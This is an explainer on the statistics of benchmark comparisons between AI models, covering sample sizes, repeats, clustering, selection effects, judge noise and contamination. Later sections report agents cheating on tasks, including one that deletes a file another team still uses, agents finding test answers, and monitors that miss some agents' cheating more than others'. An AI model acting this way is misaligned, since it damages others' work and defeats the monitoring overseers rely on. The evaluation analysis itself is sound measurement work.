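If each answer costs the same and good questions are free, asking a new question is always better than repeating an old one, because $N$ divides every term that $K$ divides, plus others. The table shows how quickly repeats become expensive. It assumes two models near 70% accuracy with a 2-point gap, a fixed prompt, and question variance that makes up a fifth of the total paired variance. That share is roughly the upper end of what Wang typically found on MATH500.

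| Questions available | Answers needed per question | Total answers per model |
|---|---|---|
| 4,121 | 1 | 4,121 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 6,000 |
| 1,500 | 5 | 7,500 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 19,000 |
| 800 | no number is enough | – |

Benchmarks usually have a fixed set of questions, though, so repeats may be the only way to detect a small gap without changing the test. Repeats help most when the models are closely related. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error from questions was about a sixth of the standard error from seeds. Averaging 36 answers per question would make the two equal and reduce the total standard error to about a quarter of the seed standard error for single answers. Further repeats would mostly shrink the smaller part of the noise.

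When new questions cost money, the best number of answers lies somewhere between these cases. Let a new question cost $c_q$ to write and check, and let one answer from each model cost $c_a$ for the pair. A budget $C$ pays for $N = C/(c_q + Kc_a)$ questions, so the variance of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{C}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2}{K}\right)(c_q + Kc_a).$$

Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term that grows with $K$ and one that shrinks. Their sum is smallest at

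$$K = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{S,A}^2 + \sigma_{S,B}^2}{\omega^2} \times \frac{c_q}{c_a}}.$$

If the seed variances add up to four times the question variance and a new question costs as much as a pair of answers, the best choice is two answers per question. If each question takes an expert a day to write and costs 25 times as much as a pair of answers, the best choice is ten. If the calculated number is below one, the best choice is a single answer per question.

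When each question needs more than one answer, using a different prompt wording for each answer takes no more model calls than repeating the same wording, and it also reduces the terms in $\tau^2$ and $\kappa^2$. However, the evaluator has to write the variants and check that they pose the same task.

Messing tested this order of priorities on 200 MMLU questions by comparing three ways to allocate the same number of model calls. The first ran each question three times with a single prompt. The second ran each question once with a single prompt, so it covered more questions. The third, guided strategy started with a pilot of 30 questions and used the estimated variances to choose whether to add questions, prompts or repeats. It added the other 170 questions first, then more prompts.

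The strategy with three repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided strategy, depending on the budget. When each question was asked once, the error fell until the questions ran out. The guided strategy kept improving and reached about half that error at the larger budgets. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 97% of the time, while the intervals from three repeats contained it 91% and 93% of the time at the two smallest budgets.

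Adding prompts could halve the error, even though prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, probably because the experiment measured error against accuracy on the 200-question pool. Once a strategy had used the whole pool, no question noise remained and the prompt was the main source of error. If the experiment had measured error against accuracy on all of MMLU, the choice of 200 questions alone would have left a standard error of about 2.5 points, which extra prompts would hardly have reduced. The experiment also estimated single models' scores, whereas part of the prompt noise would have cancelled in a gap between two models.

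Repeats were an even worse use of money in Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which other AI models judge the answers. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the original design and lowered the error by only about another 5%. Most of the noise came from disagreement between judges, which repeated answers can't reduce.

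### What a pilot can and can't estimate

A pilot is a small trial run used to estimate the variances in the formulas. Both models answer each sampled question at least twice under each of several prompt variants. Related questions, such as those about one passage, should be sampled together, as Miller recommends, because otherwise the pilot can't show how strongly their results are linked.

The small-$K$ correction is essential here. If A and B answer each pilot question twice, the variance of the differences between their average marks is 0.1004, while the true $\omega^2$ is 0.0024. An evaluator who skipped the correction would conclude that no number of repeats could bring the standard error on 100 questions below 3.2 points, and would add questions the test doesn't need. The true limit is 0.5 points. Miller assumes a pilot with many answers per question, which makes the bias small, but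 with Wang's correction a few answers are enough to avoid it.

Even an unbiased pilot gives only a rough plan. With 100 questions and one answer each, A and B would disagree on about 20, but chance could easily make that 12 or 28. The estimated number of questions needed for a 4-point gap would then be anywhere from about 600 to 1,400 instead of 973. The number of prompt variants needed is even harder to estimate because it depends on $\tau^2$, and after a pilot with five variants, the true $\tau^2$ could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times it.

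The gap observed in the pilot is a bad choice for $\delta$ because it can favor the wrong model. A outscored B by 4 points in their first single run, although B's true score is 4 points higher. Instead, $\delta$ should be the smallest gap that would change a decision, such as the improvement that would justify paying more for a model. The evaluator can set it before seeing any scores.

Pilots are more dependable for deciding what to add next. In Messing's simulations, the variance estimates identified the most useful design change every time under the default assumptions, and one small pilot gave the same general advice as a full run eight times as large. One or two factors usually accounted for most of the variance. But a pilot measures only the noise from the factors it varies, so one that uses three near-identical prompts will suggest that prompts don't matter. Messing recommends varying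 whatever will vary in actual use and treating the result as a diagnosis, not a mechanical rule.

### When the benchmark is very small

The factor of 2.8 comes from the normal curve. Wang treats the normal approximation as adequate above about 100 questions, while Bowyer and colleagues warn that it gives poor error bars on small benchmarks. For a paired comparison with one answer per model to each question, the number of questions on which the models disagree matters more than the total number of questions. Two weak models may disagree on only ten of 240 questions, and the normal approximation is crude with so few disagreements.

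Exact tests calculate the probabilities directly. For a single score, the binomial distribution gives a model that answers all 100 questions correctly a 95% interval from 96.4% to 100%, while the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. For two models, the exact sign test requires a lead of at least six questions, which is 20 points on a 30-question AIME test with single runs. For scores near 50% on the same test, the approximate formula gives a minimum detectable gap of about 26 points.

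With repeated answers, an evaluator can use a permutation test, which doesn't rely on a normal curve. The evaluator first takes the difference between the two models' average marks on each question. If the models were equally good on every question, swapping their names on any question would not change the probability of the results. A computer therefore swaps the names at random on about half the questions, recalculates the gap, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

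The same method applied to prompts shows why having so few variants is a problem. If B leads under all five variants, the p-value is still 6.25%, the same as when one model wins all five questions on which two models differ. Six prompts can reach the 5% level without an assumption about the shape of the distribution, but five can reach it only with one, such as the assumption the $t$ threshold depends on.

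Exact tests prevent false confidence, but they can't make up for too few questions. If a 30-question benchmark is too short to detect a 5-point gap, an exact test will usually be inconclusive too.

### The Remote Labor Index

Anthropic's latest results on the Remote Labor Index make a useful test case because the gaps range from very large to tiny. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 freelance projects, of which 10 are public and 230 are reserved for scoring. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also says it scores 230. But its published rates include 8.33% and 6.25%, which are 20 and 15 projects out of 240 and don't match any whole number out of 230. Anthropic's 20.8% and 17.9% also fit only 240. Using 230 instead would make the standard errors only 2% larger.

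According to the leaderboard, "There is no confidence interval for Automation Rate" (its name for the score), but readers can calculate one. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% has a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side. The table shows how many projects would be needed to detect each gap with 80% power, assuming the true gap equals the observed one.

| Comparison | Gap | Projects needed |
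|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 20.0 points | about 42 |
| Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | 3.3 | about 1,110 |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 0.4 | about 75,000 |

With 240 projects, the smallest detectable gap between models that score near 21% is 7.4 points. The benchmark was more than large enough to detect Fable 5.2's lead, but it can't rank the other three models. The largest gap among them, between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, has a z-score of only 1.3.

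Repeated attempts would help somewhat but would be expensive. If question variance is a fifth of the total here too, five attempts per project would lower the minimum detectable gap to 4.4 points, and unlimited attempts would lower it to 3.3. In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, so one attempt at all 240 projects could cost up to $12,000 for most models and $36,000 for Fable 5. Human evaluators then have to inspect every result. The Center tried an automated judge, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%.

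A new project may cost about as much as running the models on it. Mazeika and colleagues bought work samples for an average of $41 and kept fewer than half of the 550 they collected, so each one they used cost roughly $100. One attempt by each of two models at the $50 limit costs about the same. With the same assumption about question variance, the cost formula gives two attempts per project as the best choice, though this leaves out the cost of review and marking.

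Harnesses add more uncertainty. The Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, each company's own coding agent. A gap between the two companies' models in those tests therefore includes the effect of the different harnesses, which is noise if the claim is about the models alone.

If the harness interaction were as large as on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the standard error of Fable 5.2's 20.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra would rise from 3.0 to 5.8 points. The z-score would fall from 6.8 to 3.5, so the lead would still be clear. For models scoring near 21%, however, the minimum detectable gap would rise from 7.4 points to about 16.

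At launch, the benchmark's best agent successfully completed only six of the 240 projects, so any two agents both failed nearly all of them, and those shared failures didn't show which agent was better. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare two agents' work side by side and choose the one closer to success, which produces a result for every project even when both agents fail. With 240 such comparisons, a test would have 80% power to detect an agent that wins 59% of the time. Wang argues that small, hard benchmarks will need more information per question for this reason. But an agent can win many of these comparisons with work that no client would accept, so a clear lead in them doesn't establish a higher automation rate.

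## When can a statistically clear gap still mislead?

With enough questions, prompts and repeated answers, almost any true gap will exceed 1.96 standard errors. But a standard error covers only the noise the evaluator accounted for, and a clear gap in one kind of score may not apply to the decision a reader has to make.

### Related questions

The usual formulas assume that questions are independent, but many benchmarks draw questions in groups, called clusters, such as several questions about one passage or the same problem in ten languages. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so its errors cancel out less than the formulas assume.

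The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus a covariance for every pair. Miller keeps the covariances between questions in the same cluster. In practice, the evaluator subtracts the mean score from every mark and adds up the results within each cluster $c$ to get a total $d_c$. The standard error is then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c d_c^2}.$$

Squaring each total brings in every pair of questions in that cluster. If every cluster has $m$ questions and the marks of any two questions in a cluster have a correlation of $r$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)r}$. For example, if a model scores 60% on 100 questions about 20 passages, with five questions each, its standard error is 4.9 points when the marks within a passage are uncorrelated. If the model always gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, the test has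 only 20 independent results and the standard error is 11 points.

Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The last two columns follow from his ratios, assuming clusters of equal size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE divided by usual SE | Implied correlation | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
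| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |

The two reading tests differ so much that an evaluator can't reuse a ratio from a similar benchmark. Miller also concludes that the intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for reading tests.

These ratios apply to a single model's score. For a gap, the evaluator applies the same formula to the difference between the two models' marks. Difficulty that both models share on a passage then cancels out, and only passages that favour one model add noise. In Miller's example, two invented models score 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. The unpaired formula for independent questions gives this 2.7-point gap a z-score of 2.3. With pairing and clustering, the gap's standard error is 1.7 points and its 95% interval includes zero. Wang's rule of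 thumb for the paired noise ignores clusters, so it would also be too optimistic here.

### Many runs of 25 scenarios

The same problem arises when an evaluator runs a few test situations many times. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using. The cheating rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these scenarios belong to 11 environments and that the company repeats each variant five times.

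Suppose an agent cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24. Its cheating rate is 4%, and rerunning the same scenarios always gives the same figure. But if 4% of all possible scenarios trigger cheating, about 36% of fresh sets of 25 would contain none of them, and the agent's measured rate would be 0%. The standard error is 3.9 points, whether the evaluator runs each scenario five times or a thousand times. An analyst who treated every run as independent would instead calculate 1.8 points with five runs per scenario and 0.12 points with a thousand.

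Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which implies a standard error of about 1.7 points. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. With only 25 scenarios, this gap can be significant on an exact sign test only if Opus 5.5 cheated more often than Astra in at least six of them. If all of Opus 5.5's cheating happened in five scenarios or fewer, more runs of the same 25 can't make the gap significant. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. If its standard error grows roughly with the square root of its rate, its gap from Opus 5.5 has an unpaired z-score of about 1.4.

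The largest gaps remain clear even if each of the 11 environments counts as a single observation. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and its gap from Opus 5.5 would then have a standard error of about 16 points and a z-score of 3.7. Gray Swan would need more scenarios, preferably in new environments, to rank the models near the top.

### The best of several tries

A developer can test several versions of a model, or one version several times, and publish only the highest score. Suppose $K$ versions all have the same true score $\mu$, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that all $K$ noise terms stay below $x$ standard deviations is $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest one, and its mean gives the expected inflation:

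$$E[\text{best score}] - \mu = \sigma\,E[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)] = \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,K\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the normal density. Model A's expected score is 60, and its reruns have a standard deviation of 3.2 points.

| Tries | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Expected best score for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 63.7 |
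| 10 | 1.54 | 64.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 66.3 |

If A's published score is the best of ten tries, it would be expected to beat a single run of B, whose expected score is 64. The usual error bar wouldn't show this, because it assumes the score comes from one run that wasn't selected for its result.

Messing applied the formula to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, where Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch and published only the best. The inflation is in Elo points, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of votes. The first column of results comes from resampling 4,676 matches, with a median of 163 per model. The second is a projection to 3,464 votes per model, the median on the live leaderboard at launch.

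| Who judges the matches | Inflation, 163 matches per model | Inflation, 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 Elo | 10 Elo |
| One AI judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three AI judges and five prompts | 32 | 7 |

The often-quoted figures of 45 and 56 describe a small sample of matches. At the live leaderboard's size, picking the top scorer among equally good variants would add only about 10 Elo under human voting. With a single AI judge and a single prompt, more matches don't average out the judge's preferences, so a developer can still exploit them by looking for a variant that happens to suit that judge.

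Real variants also differ in quality, so the winner's lead is partly real. If true scores and noise are both normally distributed, the expected fraction of the winner's lead over the average variant that comes from luck is $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation among the variants. With $\rho = 0.5$, about 3 points of a 6-point lead would disappear in a new test. The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of results and publish its score from another. The second set needs new questions as well as new answers, because new answers to the same questions remove only the seed luck.

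### Many pairs and many benchmarks

A reader who searches a leaderboard for significant gaps is also selecting results. Gray Swan tested 20 models, which form 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 9.5 false alarms on average. If their noise were also equal and independent, the gap between the best and worst scores would typically be about 2.6 times the standard error of a difference between two models.

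The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 190 pairs, it raises the threshold from 1.96 to 3.65 standard errors. A developer who compares one new model with 19 rivals needs a gap of 3.0 standard errors. Someone who chose models A and B before seeing any scores can keep the threshold of 1.96.

Testing one pair on many benchmarks creates the same risk. Two equally good models have a 64% chance of at least one significant gap on 20 independent benchmarks. Wang suggests looking at the whole list of z-scores and combining them:

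$$\bar{z} = \frac{\sum_i w_i z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of benchmark $i$. In Miller's example, the first invented model leads by 2.5 points on the mathematics benchmark MATH and trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. The z-scores are 3.6, −1.5 and −1.6. With equal weights the combined value is 0.3, so the results favour neither model, although one has the only significant win and the other wins on two benchmarks out of three.

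If every question gets equal weight instead, $w_i = \sqrt{N_i}$ and the combined value is 1.8, because MATH, with 5,000 questions, counts for much more than HumanEval, with 164. Wang prefers weights that reflect each benchmark's importance, with equal weights as the baseline. Picking the weights after seeing the scores introduces another selection effect.

### A finished model or a training method

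A customer choosing between A and B wants to compare two finished models, but developers often claim that one training method or dataset produces better models than another. Training with a new seed gives a different model, so with only one model per method, even an infinite benchmark can't show how differently another model trained the same way would have scored.

If a developer trains $R$ copies with each method, and the copies' true scores have variance $\sigma_T^2$, the variance of the gap between the methods is

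$$\frac{2\sigma_T^2}{R} + \text{the test noise}.$$

More questions and more answers reduce only the test noise.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026) shows how large the first term can be. Its team retrained one configuration of a Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the seed. The copies scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 items, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The team puts the usual sampling margin at 3.4 points and calls the training variance roughly twice as large. If 3.4 is a 95% margin, the sampling standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times that.

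The estimate of this spread is very rough because it comes from only three copies, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The weak copy also left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so part of its drop may come from formatting rather than worse reasoning. Still, the result undermined five conclusions the team had already written down. One was that carefully chosen training examples helped, based on a drop of only 0.5 points when the team drew the same number at random.

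The team calculated that, at a spread of 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point effect with 90% power would take about 11 copies per method, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. With three copies per method, the standard error from training alone is 3.6 points. The $t$ threshold is 2.78, so the methods would have to differ by 10 points for the gap to be statistically clear.

Two effects in the study were each 6.9 points. The effect of a second training phase came from 15 separately trained models and had a p-value of 0.0008 in a permutation test. The loss from teaching the model to reason in the language of the question came from a single run, so the team reported it without interpreting it.

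Training noise isn't always this large. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in their starting values. On HellaSwag, the models' scores had a standard deviation of just 0.21 points. The spread between models was smaller than the 95% sampling margin, which is 1.96 standard errors, on all 13 benchmarks, but it was larger than one standard error on five of them, including MATH and the question-answering test Natural Questions.

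Wang compared models that differed only in training seed, using the same test one would use to compare two different models. If seeds made no real difference, about 5% of the pairs should show a gap with a p-value below 0.05. The share was higher on Natural Questions and lower on HellaSwag. A significant gap between two such models can be real, in that one finished model is better, even though both were trained with the same method.

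A new training seed can change the results on many questions together, so developers have to measure training noise by comparing scores across whole models trained with different seeds. The table of answers that efficiently measures seed noise for one finished model doesn't work for this.

### One answer, a vote or a checked answer

The mean score is the chance that a single answer is right. But some users collect several answers and take the most common one, and others have software check answers until one passes. Wang gives examples in which using several answers in these ways changes which model is better.

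Suppose one model is right 60% of the time on every question and another 90% of the time, and each question has two possible answers. The 30-point gap in mean accuracy is obvious. But if each model answers every question 101 times and a majority vote decides, the first is right about 98% of the time and the second almost always, so the gap nearly disappears. The user pays for 101 answers, though, so the second model is still better value if an answer costs the same from either.

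Voting can also widen a gap. On each of the 40 questions that separate A and B, A has a 50% chance of answering correctly and B has a 60% chance. If these questions have two options, taking the majority vote of 101 answers leaves A at 50% and raises B to about 98%. B's lead on the whole benchmark grows from 4 points to 19.

A reliable checker, such as a program that verifies mathematical proofs, can reverse the ranking of two models when each gets several tries per question. In Wang's example, one model has a 10% chance of solving each question on any try. The other always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, so it leads by 50% to 10% in mean accuracy. With a checker and $K$ tries, the first model solves a share $1 - 0.9^K$ of the questions. It overtakes the second at seven tries and reaches 99% at 44, while the second stays at 50%. Wang notes that the later stages of training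 can produce this trade-off when they raise mean accuracy by making a model's answers less varied.

In the last case, the gap is real but tiny. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly, and another has a 61% chance. With one answer per question, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, so nobody would notice the difference. With 375 answers per question, the test has 80% power to detect it, and a typical 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Yet with enough answers per question, majority voting would bring both models to 100%.

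Wang concludes that evaluators need a standard for effect size that is separate from significance. An evaluator who set 2 points as the smallest gap that would justify switching models can read that interval as evidence against switching, even though it excludes zero. The evaluator likewise chooses between scoring single answers, votes or checked answers according to how people will use the models, then applies the paired comparison to the resulting scores.

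### When other models do the marking

Developers often use AI models as judges on tasks without an answer key. Messing separated the sources of noise in the mean score on the safety benchmark AILuminate, using three judges, several prompts and 141 responses from four models.

| Source | Share of the variance of the mean score |
|---|---|
| Judge (some are stricter overall) | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
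| Item and judge in combination | 16.7% |
| Prompt and judge in combination | 12.4% |

The three rows that involve judges add up to 73%. Messing repeated the analysis leaving out one judge at a time, and the total stayed between 68% and 83%, so no single unusual judge explains this result. Most responses were clearly safe. The disagreement came from the roughly 6% that were borderline, such as refusals that may not have been good enough.

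These shares describe a score, not the gap between two scores. If one strict judge marks both A and B, it lowers both scores, and most of the 43.8% cancels in the comparison. A judge distorts the gap when it is harder on one model's answers than on the other's. An item in this analysis is one model's response to one prompt, so the 16.7% may include some of that preference, but Messing's split has no separate term for it. More questions or repeated answers wouldn't average out such a preference; only more judges would.

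Adding data under one judge can make an error bar less trustworthy, because the interval narrows around that judge's results. In Messing's simulation on Chatbot Arena matches, 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average result of all judges and prompts only 78% of the time at 2,000 matches.

The obvious fix is to have several judges score both models. Averaging scores across three judges and five prompts also raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers from 1 to 5. But judges can agree and still be wrong, because they may all share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. Detecting a shared bias requires a sample with trusted human marks.

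### Errors that repetition can't remove

A standard error contains no information about whether a result's long-run average is the right number.

Suppose A's training data contained the answers to half of the questions it would otherwise always fail. Its expected score rises from 60 to 70, which puts it 6 points ahead of B instead of 4 behind. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with these proportions and many sampled answers per question, the standard error of the gap is about 1 point, so A's false lead has a z-score of about 6. Adding more questions from the same leaked source would raise the z-score further. A leak that raises both models' scores equally doesn't change the gap, but readers seldom know what each developer trained on.

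Standard checks for leaked questions can miss them, as the Greek study found with its own benchmark. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Agents can also find answers during the test. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates. Its staff used a transcript-reading tool to look for such cases and confirmed each reported instance by hand, but the tool may have missed some.

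A monitor can create a false gap between two AI agents if it misses a larger share of one agent's cheating than the other's. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to find cheating by agents and describes the measured rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches the same share of every agent's cheating, the agents stay in the right order. But if two agents both cheat in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 80% of one agent's cases and 40% of the other's, the measured rates are 8% and 4%. With enough runs and scenarios, that difference will be statistically significant.

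Evaluators can look for leaks by writing new questions of the same kind after both models have finished training. In the example with A and B, A leads by 6 points on the old questions, but B leads by 4 on the new ones. If each model answers 1,000 old and 1,000 new questions 20 times each, the standard error of this 10-point change is about 1.1 points. A shift that large can't be sampling noise, though the evaluator still has to check that the new questions test the same skill.
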